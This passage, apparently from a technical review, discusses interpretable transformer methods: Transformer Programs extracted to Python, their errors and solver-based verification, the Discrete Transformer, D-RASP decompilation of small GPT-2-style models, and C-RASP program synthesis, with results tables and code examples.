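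The jump on double histogram is hard to interpret because each configuration used the same single starting point. With a vocabulary of 8 and the same length, prefix-sum counts lowered accuracy on this task from 64.48% to 55.56%. Since the counts helped so much in one setting and hurt in this easier one, they may have changed little except which run happened to succeed. Across all 15 combinations of task and setting, prefix-sum counts improved accuracy in nine, reduced it in five and made no difference in one.

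Frequency ranking improved in all three settings, but by at most 3.1 points. The running counts contain the information needed to break ties, because a symbol's running count is zero exactly where it first occurs. The small gain suggests that the main difficulty is combining such information into a ranking.

### Changing the training examples

Lee and colleagues got much larger gains by changing the training data. For addition, they adjusted the mix so that 25% of problems had two one-digit numbers, 55% had two two-digit numbers, and 20% had one of each. With the same number of layers, heads and MLPs, sequence accuracy rose from 2.73% to 58.48%. On addition with hints, a similar change raised accuracy from 39.66% to 65.20%.

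Besides the new balance, the networks had more examples (50,000 instead of 20,000 before the train-test split), and the addition network had a larger cardinality. For the final models, Lee and colleagues increased the heads per layer from 16 to 24 and changed the length of training. The final addition network also had eight MLPs per layer instead of two. Accuracy then reached 76.30% on addition and 84.22% on addition with hints.

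The rise from 2.73% to 58.48% supports the view that training was a large part of the problem, since the network had no more layers, heads or MLPs than before. But the new data may also make the test easier. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible problems have two one-digit numbers, yet they make up a quarter of the examples. If the test set has the same mix, a program that solved only these problems would score 25%.

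The training and test sets can also overlap. There are 50,000 examples but only 10,000 different problems, so if both sets come from the same generator, well over 90% of test problems should also appear in training. A table of memorized answers would then score higher than the final program's 76.30%. The program still makes basic mistakes, such as dropping the carry in 19 + 22 and answering 31.

Lee and colleagues also added more tied counts to the frequency-ranking data. Sequence accuracy rose from 16.45% to 57.60%, but the higher figure is for the soft model, so the final program could be much less accurate. This experiment also used a different test distribution and more data.

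Adding more examples of the old kind doesn't help with this task. With 50,000 examples requested instead of 20,000, average token accuracy fell from 81.78% to 69.16%. One possible reason is that only 1,554 different inputs have four symbols or fewer. Once a sample without duplicates includes most of these, enlarging it raises the share of longer inputs, which are harder.

Adding training examples of known errors can also increase errors. A training recipe with many repeated values fixed the histogram program, but on sorting it raised the average number of errors from 11 to 48 across all 19,530 possible inputs. Lee and colleagues suspect that these examples displaced other inputs the network needed. After about 30 exploratory training runs, they found one sorting network that made no errors, but the networks from the other four runs with the same recipe made between 1 and 68.

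## What the extracted Python code explains

Friedman and colleagues convert the discretized Transformer Program directly into equivalent Python, so they don't have to show afterwards that the code matches the network, as researchers explaining an ordinary network do. For example, if the code copies the previous token at some point, the network does too.

The Python code also makes it easier to trace cause and effect. In a codebook model, researchers have to guess what a code means and then test the guess by intervening. In a Transformer Program, every later step that uses a variable refers to it by name, so a reader can find all of those steps by searching the file. The reader can then overwrite the variable in a debugger and run the rest of the program to see what changes.

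Both advantages apply only to the hard model, which may be less accurate than the soft model it came from. The match also depends on the classifier's arithmetic. In one ranking program that Lee and colleagues examined, the top two answers scored 13.77100 and 13.76628, which would tie if rounded to two decimal places.

Even a perfect match leaves open whether a person can learn from the code how the program solves its task.

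### A sorting program built from hints

Sorting is a good test because a short solution exists. Leaving out the start marker, the RASP program by Weiss and colleagues comes down to this:

```
smaller    = select(tokens, tokens, <) or
             (select(tokens, tokens, ==) and
              select(indices, indices, <))
target_pos = selector_width(smaller)
result     = aggregate(select(target_pos, indices, ==), tokens)
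```

For each value, the program selects the values that belong before it, which are all smaller values and any equal ones that occur earlier. The number of selected values is the value's place in the output, counting from zero. For the input 4 1 3 1, the counts are 3, 0, 2 and 1, so the 4 goes last and the first 1 goes first. A reader can see from these lines why the program sorts every input correctly.

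Friedman and colleagues studied a learned sorting program with two layers and four heads per layer. It has over 99% token accuracy and takes up about 300 lines, without the classifier's weights. This is the rule for one head in the first layer:

```
def predicate_0_0(position, token):
    if position in {0}:
        return token == "3"
    if position in {1, 2}:
        return token == "1"
    if position in {3, 4, 5, 6}:
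        return token == "4"
    if position in {7}:
        return token == "0"
```

At positions 1 and 2, the head searches the input for a 1, and at positions 3 to 6 it searches for a 4. If it finds one, the classifier raises the score of that value at that position. Here is what the head writes for the same input:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Head's output | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
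| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The values range from 0 to 4, so a 1 usually belongs near the start and a 4 near the end. The hint is wrong at position 3, so other parts of the program have to outweigh it there. The branches for positions 0 and 7 may still matter even though these positions never hold a value to sort, because a later head could read what this one writes there.

Friedman and colleagues also used a debugger to find a pair of heads that together pass a token from an early position to later ones and a token from a late position to earlier ones. Each of these findings is clear, but together they don't explain why the program is right more than 99% of the time. Friedman and colleagues say that the learned solutions include "both brittle heuristics and sensible strategies".

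This network can't directly use the RASP solution, because no single head can select all smaller values. Ordinary transformers don't always use it either. Weiss and colleagues found that transformers with one layer could sort with 99.0% average accuracy, although the RASP program needs two layers. These transformers appeared to count how often each symbol occurs and work out the order from the counts, which is possible because the alphabet is limited.

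Many of the learned rules depend on position. In three-layer programs for the algorithmic tasks, 79% of the first-layer categorical heads use position as their query and 83% use it as their key, according to the slides from Friedman and colleagues' talk. A head that uses position for both attends to the same positions whatever the tokens are. Such a rule is easy to read, but it doesn't show why those positions matter for the task.

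### Features whose weights add up

The program that finds names in news articles has to distinguish the first word of a place name from the first word of an organization's name, two labels that are easy to confuse. To see how it does this, Friedman and colleagues compared the classifier's weights for the two labels and listed the features with the largest differences.

Many of these features describe the word itself. Others come from its position or from heads that read neighbouring words, such as the head described earlier that detects a preceding "at" or "In". Friedman and colleagues suggest reading programs for complex tasks as collections of separate, readable features instead of a single algorithm.

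The network has four word variables, one position variable, 16 heads and two MLPs, so the score for each label is a sum of 23 weights. A reader can print all 23 for any word and see which ones determined the predicted label. The list of largest differences is less informative because it leaves out how often each feature occurs and how features combine. In a phrase like "at Reuters", the preposition raises the score for a place while the name may raise the score for an organization, and the prediction depends on the exact weights.

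They also give an example from the program that classifies questions, in which the question begins with "how many people" and so asks for a number. The program averages its final states over all the words before classifying, so every word contributes to the scores. The variables for "world", a later word, favour a place as the answer, but the heads' outputs at that word favour a number.

The code for one of these heads shows a reason. The head copies a word group from a position near the start of the question to the word "world". The group includes "how", "when", "year", "time" and "date", so it provides a clue about the type of question.

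This explains one score well, but parts of the rule remain odd. The same group also includes "are", "for" and "there", which have little to do with numbers. The current word's group determines whether the head copies from position 1, 2, 4 or 5, and the code doesn't explain why some words use position 1 and others position 4.

### A histogram program that could not answer seven

Lee and colleagues used the code to investigate errors. One of their histogram programs, which outputs how often each symbol occurs, was correct on every test input. But for an input of seven copies of the symbol 4, it outputs 6 at every position instead of 7.

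The code for the counting head is correct. At a 4, the head selects all the 4s and adds 1 for each, so it counts seven. The error comes from the classifier, which cannot output 7. Its table of weights has columns only for the answers 1 to 6 because no training input had the answer 7.

Only six possible inputs require that answer, one for each symbol. Lee and colleagues then tested a second histogram network of the same size, trained from a different starting point, on all 335,922 inputs of one to seven symbols. It got 42 wrong, including all six inputs with a count of seven. The other 36 errors were among the 216 inputs in which the highest count is six. The missing label can't explain those errors, because the network had a label for 6. Lee and colleagues don't trace their cause.

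A normal test can easily miss such rare errors. The 42 inputs are about one in 8,000 of all possible inputs, so a test of 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random would contain none of them about 78% of the time.

To fix the problem, Lee and colleagues changed the training data so that 45% of the examples had high counts. Most of these consisted of a single repeated symbol, and in the rest one symbol filled at least half of the input. They retrained the network from five starting points, and each of the five hard models answered all 335,922 inputs correctly.

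The code showed that the program counted correctly, which narrowed the error to a later step. Someone could have found the missing label without the code, since any classifier has a fixed list of possible answers.

It is harder to explain why the retrained program now works. For one of the five, Lee and colleagues added up the scores for the seven 4s by hand:

| Contribution | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
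|---|---|---|
| Count of 4s (7) | 8.769 | −7.019 |
| Sum of the counts at all seven positions (49) | 102.845 | 192.605 |
| All other contributions | −57.205 | −117.785 |
| Total | 54.409 | 67.800 |

The program counts to seven, but this count alone favours the answer 6. Another head adds up the seven counts to get 49, and this larger number changes the answer to 7.

Simpler weights would have been enough. If the classifier gave each answer $a$ the score

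$$ac - \frac{a^2}{2},$$

where $c$ is the count, the highest score would always go to $a = c$. For a count of seven, the answer 6 would score 24 and the answer 7 would score 24.5. Training found a more roundabout set of weights that is also right on every input, but someone reading them would have trouble seeing that without running the program.

### Correct counts and wrong rankings

The extracted code less completely explains frequency ranking, the task of listing the different values in an input from most to least frequent. For the input 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, the correct answer is 4 3 1, but Lee and colleagues' best baseline program answers 4 4 1.

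To find out why the second answer is wrong, they looked at a head that counts the 4s at positions 1 and 2. It correctly finds four. The classifier multiplies this count by about −2.146 for the answer 3 and by −0.361 for the answer 4, with these results:

| Contribution | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All other contributions | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

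Without the count, the correct answer is ahead by about 0.1. The count lowers both scores but lowers the score for 3 much more, so 4 ends up ahead by about 7.

The table shows that a correct count can contribute to a wrong answer, but not that the program would have been right without the count. The answer 1 has a total of 10.887, which is also higher than the total for 3. Lee and colleagues don't report how much the count changes the total for 1, so 1 might have won without it.

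Choosing this head as the cause is also somewhat arbitrary. Each score can have 99 terms, from the network's 96 heads and MLPs and the three input variables. The row for all other contributions combines 98 of them. If any of those favours 4 over 3 by more than 7.043, leaving it out would also reverse the order.

Lee and colleagues point out that later heads and MLPs may also use the count. Subtracting one term from the final score doesn't remove the count's effect on them. A better test would set the head's output to zero, rerun the rest of the program and check whether the second answer changes to 3. They don't report this test, although the Python code should make it easy.

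Another program, trained on more inputs with tied counts, answers 4 1 1 on the same input. Its head with the same name, `num_attn_0_5`, follows a different rule. At each 3, it counts the 3s and correctly finds two. Before this count is included, 3 scores higher than 1, by 17.165 to 11.629. Including it puts 1 ahead, by 13.771 to 9.036.

The answer 4 scores 13.766, so this program came within 0.005 of repeating the first program's mistake. Lee and colleagues trained the two programs from different random starting points and on different data. A finding about a head in one program therefore may not apply to the head in the same place in another.

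### Hundreds or thousands of lines

The two ranking programs have 2,145 and 2,022 lines, not counting the classifier's weights, even though their inputs contain at most seven values. Weiss and colleagues' RASP program for the same task has eight lines and uses short helper functions for counting and sorting.

The programs of Friedman and colleagues are shorter, partly because their networks are smaller. These are the lengths of their best programs before and after the conversion procedure tidies them up, including basic library functions:

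| Task | Lines before | Lines after |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 324 | 160 |
| Double histogram | 1,309 | 423 |
| Sorting | 1,503 | 635 |
| Frequency ranking | 1,880 | 666 |
| Reversal | 1,893 | 713 |
| Brackets, two types | 5,406 | 733 |
| Brackets, one type | 9,975 | 892 |

The tidying removes more than half of the lines in every program, and 91% in the program for brackets of one type, but it doesn't replace the algorithm with a simpler one. The reversal program still has 713 lines, although a two-layer network with one head per layer can solve the same task.

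During their reproduction, Oosterlaar and colleagues found the logic of the 300-line sorting program hard to follow. They also tried to analyse the programs they had trained themselves, but could not follow the flow of information well enough to draw conclusions. They say their limited experience with RASP may have contributed. Their account is still useful because they were trying to use a method they hadn't designed.

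Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that learned programs can be complicated and unintuitive. They recommend standard programming tools such as debuggers, which show what happened on one input. To learn what the program does in general, the reader has to combine observations from many inputs, which may take different branches.

Lee and colleagues say they explain particular errors but don't recover the full ranking algorithm. There may be no neat algorithm to recover, since the first of these programs gets the complete answer right only about one time in six. A poor solution made of many rules of thumb could be long even in the clearest language. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which extracts programs from ordinary transformers, reports that the code usually shrinks a lot when the model also works on longer inputs than it saw in training.

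Neither Friedman and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested whether people predict a program's answers better with the code than without it. Such a test could show how quickly the benefit declines as programs get longer.

### Searching for a counterexample

If a program is too long to understand, one may still be able to prove that it gives the right answers. Lee and colleagues used an existing tool for this, Transformer Program Verification. It translates the hard model and the task's requirements into logical constraints and passes them to Z3, a solver that either finds values satisfying all the constraints or proves that none exist.

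For the histogram task with seven symbols, the unknowns are the symbols $t_1, \dots, t_7$, each of which can take six values. In simplified form, the constraint for the counting head is

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{7} [t_j = t_i],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two symbols are equal and 0 otherwise. Further constraints describe the later heads and MLPs, the classifier's scores and the answer $y_i$ with the highest score at each position. The last constraint demands an error, which means that $y_i \neq c_i$ at one or more positions. Seven 4s satisfy all of these constraints for the first histogram program.

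When Z3 finds such an input, Lee and colleagues run the extracted Python on it to confirm that the answer is wrong. If the answer is right, they exclude the input and search again, up to 20 times. If Z3 proves that no such input exists, the program is correct at that length, provided the constraints describe it accurately. If the search runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

The constraints also have to describe the task accurately. For frequency ranking, they require the answer to include every distinct value and to order the values by descending count. Any violation is a real error, but the constraints don't cover the rule for ties, so a program could satisfy them and still order tied values wrongly.

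These are the results for the programs that Lee and colleagues selected after their changes to training, from the solver, from running every input, or from ordinary tests:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Histogram | No errors on any input of up to 7 symbols |
| Sorting | No errors on any input of up to 6 values |
| Double histogram | No errors on any input of up to 7 symbols |
| Reversal | 3 1 3 becomes 3 3 3 |
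| Brackets, one type | Error on a string of 15 brackets |
| Brackets, two types | Error on a string of 15 brackets |
| Frequency ranking | Error on an input of two values |
| Addition | Error on a sum of two one-digit numbers |
| Addition with hints | 9 + 99 gives 107 |

The six programs that failed had test accuracies below 100%, so ordinary testing had already shown that they make errors. The solver was more useful for programs with perfect test scores. Besides the histogram error, it found that the first sorting program turns six 3s into 1 3 3 3 3 3.

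Some counterexamples also show what kind of rule a program lacks. On one string with two bracket types, a program correctly labels the string invalid, then at the next position labels it as one that could still become balanced, so it does not reliably keep track of earlier violations. The two-value ranking error is less informative because Lee and colleagues trained that program only on inputs of three or more values, but the seven-value example above is within its training range.

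Verification time grows quickly with input length. For double histogram, Z3 took 5,923 seconds (about 100 minutes) to check the 46,656 inputs with a total length of seven, counting the start marker. That averages about an eighth of a second per input. At a total length of eight, Z3 had not finished after eight hours. Lee and colleagues then ran the Python program on all 279,936 inputs of that length and found no errors.

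This check still leaves out some of the program's training inputs, because it stops at seven symbols and training included inputs of eight. The result for the histogram task is similarly limited. The retrained classifier has labels only for counts of 1 to 7, so it would need another label to answer correctly for eight copies of a symbol, though the counting rule would still work.

On tasks this small, running every input is simpler than using a solver, and it doesn't require readable code. Lee and colleagues ran their exhaustive histogram and sorting checks on the hard neural models, and an ordinary transformer could be checked the same way. Discrete states should make a network easier to translate into constraints, but so far this has helped only with short inputs. With two bracket types, there are about 1.07 billion possible strings of 15 brackets, so running them all takes much more computation,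 and the solver reached its time limit on the six-layer program for that task.

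## Other ways to extract a program from a transformer

Friedman and colleagues convert every rule in a Transformer Program into Python, so the code matches the hard model but can be thousands of lines long. Two methods from 2026 produce much shorter programs. The Discrete Transformer also constrains the network during training, but its code consists of simple rules and formulas fitted to what each part of the network does. D-RASP decompilation starts from small, unconstrained transformers.

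### A transformer that passes single numbers

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Discrete Transformer. As in a Transformer Program, each variable has its own place in the residual stream, and gates select which variables a head or MLP reads. But each variable is a single real number, such as 3 or 0.25, instead of a one-hot block.

Each attention head in the network picks one position and copies a number from it unchanged. Each MLP layer consists of several small MLPs, each of which reads two numbers at one position and produces a new one. The network's output is a weighted sum of all the variables.

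Heads can select positions more flexibly than in a Transformer Program. A head turns its query number and each key number into vectors by interpolating between learned vectors. It then scores each key by adding the dot product of the key and query vectors to a learned score for the distance between their positions. This calculation would be hard to read as code, so Zhang and colleagues describe only which positions the head selects.

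During training, the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1 over 50 passes through the data, while sparsemax replaces softmax, as in Adaptive Transformer Programs. On the five tasks that Zhang and colleagues tracked, the loss fell first, and the gap between the soft and hard models closed a little later. Large networks did better with a slower schedule. On one task, lengthening the schedule from 25 to 100 passes cut the loss from 0.0037 to 0.0000004.

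### Code from tested guesses and fitted formulas

To extract the code, Zhang and colleagues run the trained network on validation data and test whether each head always attends to the token a fixed number of positions back, or whether it attends to the largest or smallest number within a recent window.

For each small MLP, they record its inputs and outputs and use symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits the data. They then work backwards from the final sum, dropping variables with very small weights and replacing the others with their rules or formulas until only the input is left.

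One task is to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. This is the extracted program in simplified notation:

```
V0 = current bit
V1 = previous bit          # from one head
V2 = previous bit          # from another head
V3 = 3.57 * (V1 - 0.41) * (V0 - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56*V3 + 0.17*V0 + 0.10*V2 + 0.07*V1
```

The line for `V3` is the formula for an MLP. There are only four possible inputs:

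| Previous bit | Current bit | V3 | Output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.47 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.47 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | −0.01 | 0 |

Multiplying out the brackets and rounding the coefficients gives

$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1},$$

where $x_t$ is the current bit. This is much easier to understand than the network's weights, and it is correct for every pair of bits.

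However, it does not show how the MLP works. Many other formulas, such as $(x_t - x_{t-1})^2$, give the same four answers. An MLP with ReLU units computes a piecewise linear function, so it can't equal a product everywhere. The formula describes the MLP's outputs on the inputs that occur.

The program for keeping a running sum modulo 3 illustrates this better. At each step, it adds a new number to the previous remainder and should output the remainder after division by 3. If $s$ is the sum of the two, the extracted code amounts to roughly

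$$0.155\,s - 0.53\left(\frac{1.25}{s + 0.59} + \frac{1.05}{s - 2.53} - 1.69\right).$$

For $s$ from 0 to 4, the formula gives approximately 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1, which are the correct remainders. Larger sums never occur, because the remainder and the new number are both at most 2. But for $s = 5$ it gives about 1.3 instead of 2, so it fits the five possible sums without expressing the rule for remainders.

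The extracted programs can also depend on the length of the input. The program for a running sum adds the number at the current position to the number nine positions earlier. This makes sense if the network writes its answers after the input. Every input in these experiments has ten numbers, so the next number to add would be nine positions before the latest running sum. With 11 input numbers, the program would have to use the number ten positions back.

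Some heads fit neither hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues found that they could ignore these heads because the extracted programs did not need their outputs, but such heads may matter on other tasks. For a task that involves looking up a value by its key, Zhang and colleagues had to add a third hypothesis, that the head attends to an equal key. Without it, the method would miss one of the most common operations in RASP programs.

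### Results against recurrent networks

Zhang and colleagues compare their method with MIPS, which Michaud and colleagues introduced in 2024. MIPS extracts programs from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running state. It approximates that state with integers and searches for formulas that update the integers.

On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, MIPS scored 100% on 21 and the Discrete Transformer scored 100% on 20. The difference is binary addition, where the Discrete Transformer scored 99%. Both scored below 100% on the other three tasks, where the Discrete Transformer scored 98% for checking brackets, 67% for binary division by 3 and 2% for simulating motion in a magnetic field.

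The comparison slightly favours the Discrete Transformer. Zhang and colleagues took most of the tasks from the MIPS paper but left out tasks, such as recognizing palindromes, whose rules their formulas can't express. They also copied the MIPS scores from that paper instead of running MIPS again.

The worst failures seem to come from training the networks, not from extracting the code. For the magnetic field, the network's average squared error in training was 112, or a typical error of about 10.6. The extracted program's error is also 10.6. For division by 3, the network and the program both have errors of about 0.47. Zhang and colleagues don't report match accuracy, which would show how closely each program follows its network.

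The Discrete Transformer can also handle real-valued quantities, such as the exponential moving average $y_t = 0.9\,y_{t-1} + 0.1\,x_t$, because only its choice of variables and positions is discrete. MIPS can't represent such values because it needs a finite set of states, and a Transformer Program can't because its MLPs become tables that list every possible input. The extracted program for the moving average had a typical error below one millionth. The largest error on the five continuous tasks was 0.009, for the height of a falling object.

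The design of the network also influences which algorithm it learns. To find the larger of two numbers, the Discrete Transformer usually computes

$$\max(x_t, x_{t-1}) = x_{t-1} + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - x_{t-1}).$$

When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, the network learned to attend to the larger number and copy it. On another task, they hid recent values from the network, and it learned an equivalent formula that used older ones. They present these restrictions as a way to steer the search for programs.

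Larger networks produced longer programs because several parts learned the same operation. The program for adding the last two numbers had 78 lines when the network had four layers, each with four heads and four small MLPs. A penalty on the weights in the final sum shortened the program to 22 lines.

### Rewriting an ordinary transformer as a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues use standard training, without constraining the network, to produce small models with the same design as OpenAI's GPT-2. The models have one, two or four layers and up to 256 dimensions in the residual stream.

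They translate each model into D-RASP, a version of RASP that stays closer to what a transformer computes. In D-RASP, `select` gives each pair of positions a real-valued score instead of true or false. `aggregate` turns these scores into weights with softmax and takes a weighted average. Element-wise operations can apply any function, and `project` turns a variable into scores for the possible outputs.

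The translation first has to deal with layer normalization, which divides each vector by its own spread. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by a constant:

$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \quad\longrightarrow\quad (x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average, $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance, $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned parameters. The new constant $\gamma'$ is trained to change the model's outputs as little as possible.

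Replacing normalization with multiplication by a constant works only if the vectors at that point in the network have similar spreads, or if the differences don't affect later computation. Normalization turns both (1, −1) and (10, −10) into (1, −1). Multiplying by 0.2 turns them into (0.2, −0.2) and (2, −2), so the second vector is still ten times as long as the first.

If the replacement is exact, the rest of the translation is exact too. At the start, the residual stream at position $i$ is $E t_i + P p_i$, where $t_i$ and $p_i$ are one-hot vectors for the token and the position, and $E$ and $P$ are the embedding matrices. The attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

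$$(E t_i + P p_i)^\top Q^\top K\,(E t_j + P p_j),$$

where $Q$ and $K$ produce the queries and keys. Multiplying this out gives four terms, one for each pairing of token or position with token or position. The term that compares tokens with tokens is

$$t_i^\top\,(E^\top Q^\top K E)\,t_j.$$

The matrix in brackets has one row and one column per token, and its entry for "a" and "b" is how strongly an "a" attends to a "b". The unlabelled coordinates of the residual stream no longer appear, so a model with 256 dimensions and one with 16 both give a matrix labelled with tokens.

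The head's output also splits into an average of tokens and an average of positions. Later layers can read either, so every route through the network needs its own variable, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. With four heads per layer and separate element-wise operations for each input, every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. A four-layer network starts with two variables and ends with 20,000. Each head also compares the available variables in pairs, so the full program has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer network with four heads.

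### Pruning the program

Huang and colleagues then remove everything that has little effect on the output. Each connection gets a trainable gate that can replace the information passing through it with a learned constant. Training balances keeping the outputs close to those of the original network against closing as many gates as possible.

They prune in stages, so they never have to write out all 16 million lines. They start with connections between whole heads and MLPs, then prune individual routes through what remains, and finish with the query–key pairs inside each head. They also try to split each MLP into single-input functions and retrain these to reproduce the original result. In the published programs, 88% of the MLP operations have a single input.

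Finally, they try to replace learned matrices and MLPs with simple operations, called primitives, from a library. One selects keys equal to the query, another selects the position just before the query, and a third keeps only the largest entry of a vector. This worked for 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP operations. For the rest, a person has to look at a matrix of numbers or at examples of a function's inputs and outputs.

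The decompilation counts as successful if the program's match accuracy, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network at every scored position, is at least 90%. The final programs average 95%.

Huang and colleagues call such a program causally faithful because they obtain it by intervening on the network. The interventions show that the remaining parts are enough to reproduce most of the network's behaviour, but not that the original network relies on those parts alone, because the program also contains constants and MLPs trained to compensate for the parts that were removed.

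### Sorting with softmax

For finding the most frequent symbol in a sequence, the 56-line and 16-million-line programs both shrink to equivalent three-line programs, which count the symbols and choose the most common one. The program for sorting is less obvious. Given the input 10 15 4 9, the network has to continue with 4 9 10 15 and an end marker. The program, slightly simplified, is:

```
s1         = select(q=token, k=token, op=learned_matrix)
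a1         = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits     = project(new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

Here `q` is the query and `k` is the key. The learned matrix gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one, and similar, low scores to all numbers that aren't larger. After writing 9, the network should therefore attend mostly to 10.

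To see how this works, suppose 10 gets a score of 6, 15 a score of 3, and 4 and 9 a score of 0. These scores are invented, and the calculation leaves out the markers but includes the 4 and 9 that the network has already written. After it writes 15, no larger number is left and all the scores are 0:

| Last number written | Weight on 4 | Weight on 9 | Weight on 10 | Weight on 15 | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
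| 9 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.944 | 0.047 | 10 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | end marker |

The element-wise operation picks the entry with the largest weight if one stands out, and otherwise produces the end marker. At the marker that separates input from output, the head favours the smallest number, so the output starts in the right place.

This is a complete and sensible sorting method in five lines, while the sorting program learned by Friedman and colleagues has about 300. But this task makes a short program easier. The network outputs one number at a time and receives its previous output as input, so it only has to find the next larger number. The Transformer Program has to fill in all positions at once, and its inputs contain repeated values, whereas the numbers here are all different.

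Line counts aren't comparable between the two methods either. The single `select` line contains a matrix with a row and a column for each of 150 numbers, so it has at least 22,500 entries. Python code extracted from a Transformer Program must state the rule for each value.

### Longer inputs and short programs

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou and colleagues suggested that a transformer trained on short inputs will also work on longer ones if the task has a short RASP program. This seems plausible because a short program usually applies the same rule at every length. Huang and colleagues tested whether transformers that generalize in this way really contain such programs. They trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. For most tasks they also varied the network's size, and the table shows a network that did well on long inputs where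 they found one:

| Task | Sequence accuracy, lengths 101–150 | Decompiled? |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 99.7% | yes |
| Most frequent bit | 100.0% | yes |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved sequences | 97.9% | yes |
| Sorting | 100.0% | yes |
| Counting from one number to another | 99.3% | yes |
| Copying, no symbol repeated | 99.1% | yes |
| Reversing, no symbol repeated | 99.6% | yes |
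| Copying, no pair of neighbours repeated | 99.7% | yes |
| Copying, with repeats | 0.0% | no |
| Whether the number of 1s is odd or even | 63.2% | no |
| Binary addition | 0.0% | no |

They also tested 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as strings of balanced brackets. At each position, the network had to list every symbol that could come next. A network generalized to longer inputs on 14 of the languages. Decompilation succeeded for nine of those 14 and for none of the other three.

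Across both groups, decompilation succeeded on 17 of the 22 tasks with generalization and on none of the six without it. Task difficulty alone does not easily explain the five exceptions. For example, decompilation worked for brackets nested up to two, four or 12 deep but failed for brackets nested up to three deep, because the network's outputs changed too much without ordinary layer normalization.

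The link between generalizing to longer inputs and being decompilable has exceptions. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of eight tasks, changing only the random starting point. All ten networks trained to copy sequences with unique pairs generalized to longer inputs, but only seven could be decompiled. None of the ten networks trained on three interleaved sequences reached 90% on long inputs, but two could be decompiled. Bakalova writes in a blog post on the method that models that do not generalize to longer inputs cannot be decompiled, but that claim is too strong given these results.

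Part of the link comes from the test itself. A program has to match its network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including those where the network makes mistakes. If the mistakes follow no simple pattern, no short program can reproduce them. Huang and colleagues therefore took six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and tried to match them only on inputs of up to 50 tokens. They could then decompile three of the networks. For the other three, match accuracy stayed close to zero after the researchers replaced layer normalization, even though these networks were almost always correct on such inputs.

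These three networks show that a network can solve a simple task without using a simple method. The results for networks that do generalize support the conjecture, but they come from small models, each trained on one artificial task. They also don't show that having a short program makes a network generalize, since both could depend on something else about its training.

### Readable programs without discrete states

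A program can be readable without having discrete states. Variables in D-RASP are real-valued, and every attention operation uses softmax. In the sorting example, `a1` is a mixture with a weight of 0.944 on the number 10 and small weights on the others. The program is still easy to understand because each coordinate stands for a particular number and only one route through the network matters.

Discrete states don't guarantee a simple program either. The frequency-ranking programs extracted from Transformer Programs have over 2,000 lines, even though every variable is a category or a whole number. Labelled variables and a small number of relevant connections may matter more for readability than discreteness. Testing this would require a comparison on the same tasks, since the published programs come from different tasks and networks.

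Discreteness still helps with verification, and it lets the code extracted from a Transformer Program reproduce the hard model exactly. A D-RASP program isn't guaranteed to reproduce its model exactly, but it describes a network that nobody designed to be readable.

It is not clear how far this method will extend to larger models. It assumes absolute position embeddings, which give each position its own vector, but most modern language models encode positions in other ways. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a short program could describe a whole language model, because its training text is so varied. They suggest that such models may contain short programs for particular tasks, since researchers have found the pair of heads that continues repeated sequences in real language models. They have not yet tested this with D-RASP.

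### Searching for a program without training a network

One can also look for a short program directly. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, search for programs in C-RASP, a version of RASP based on counting. At each position, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet a condition, compare such counts and combine the results. This program recognizes balanced brackets:

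```
opened   = number of "[" so far
closed   = number of "]" so far
violated = closed > opened
balanced = (violated has never been true) and (opened == closed)
```

On the string `[]][`, the variables are:

| Symbol | [ | ] | ] | [ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `opened` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| `closed` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| `violated` | no | no | yes | no |
| `balanced` | no | yes | no | no |

At the end, the two counts are equal, but the program rejects the string because a bracket closed too early at the third symbol. The same four lines work for strings of any length.

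Researchers use C-RASP to predict which tasks transformers can learn in a way that generalizes to longer inputs. For example, no C-RASP program can determine whether a string has an even number of 1s, and the transformer trained on that task scored only 63.2% on long inputs. Another result from the D-RASP experiments is harder to reconcile with the theory. C-RASP can't express the language of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0, but the transformer trained on it scored 100% at every tested length. Huang and colleagues could not decompile this transformer, and they point out that their test did not include especially difficult strings.

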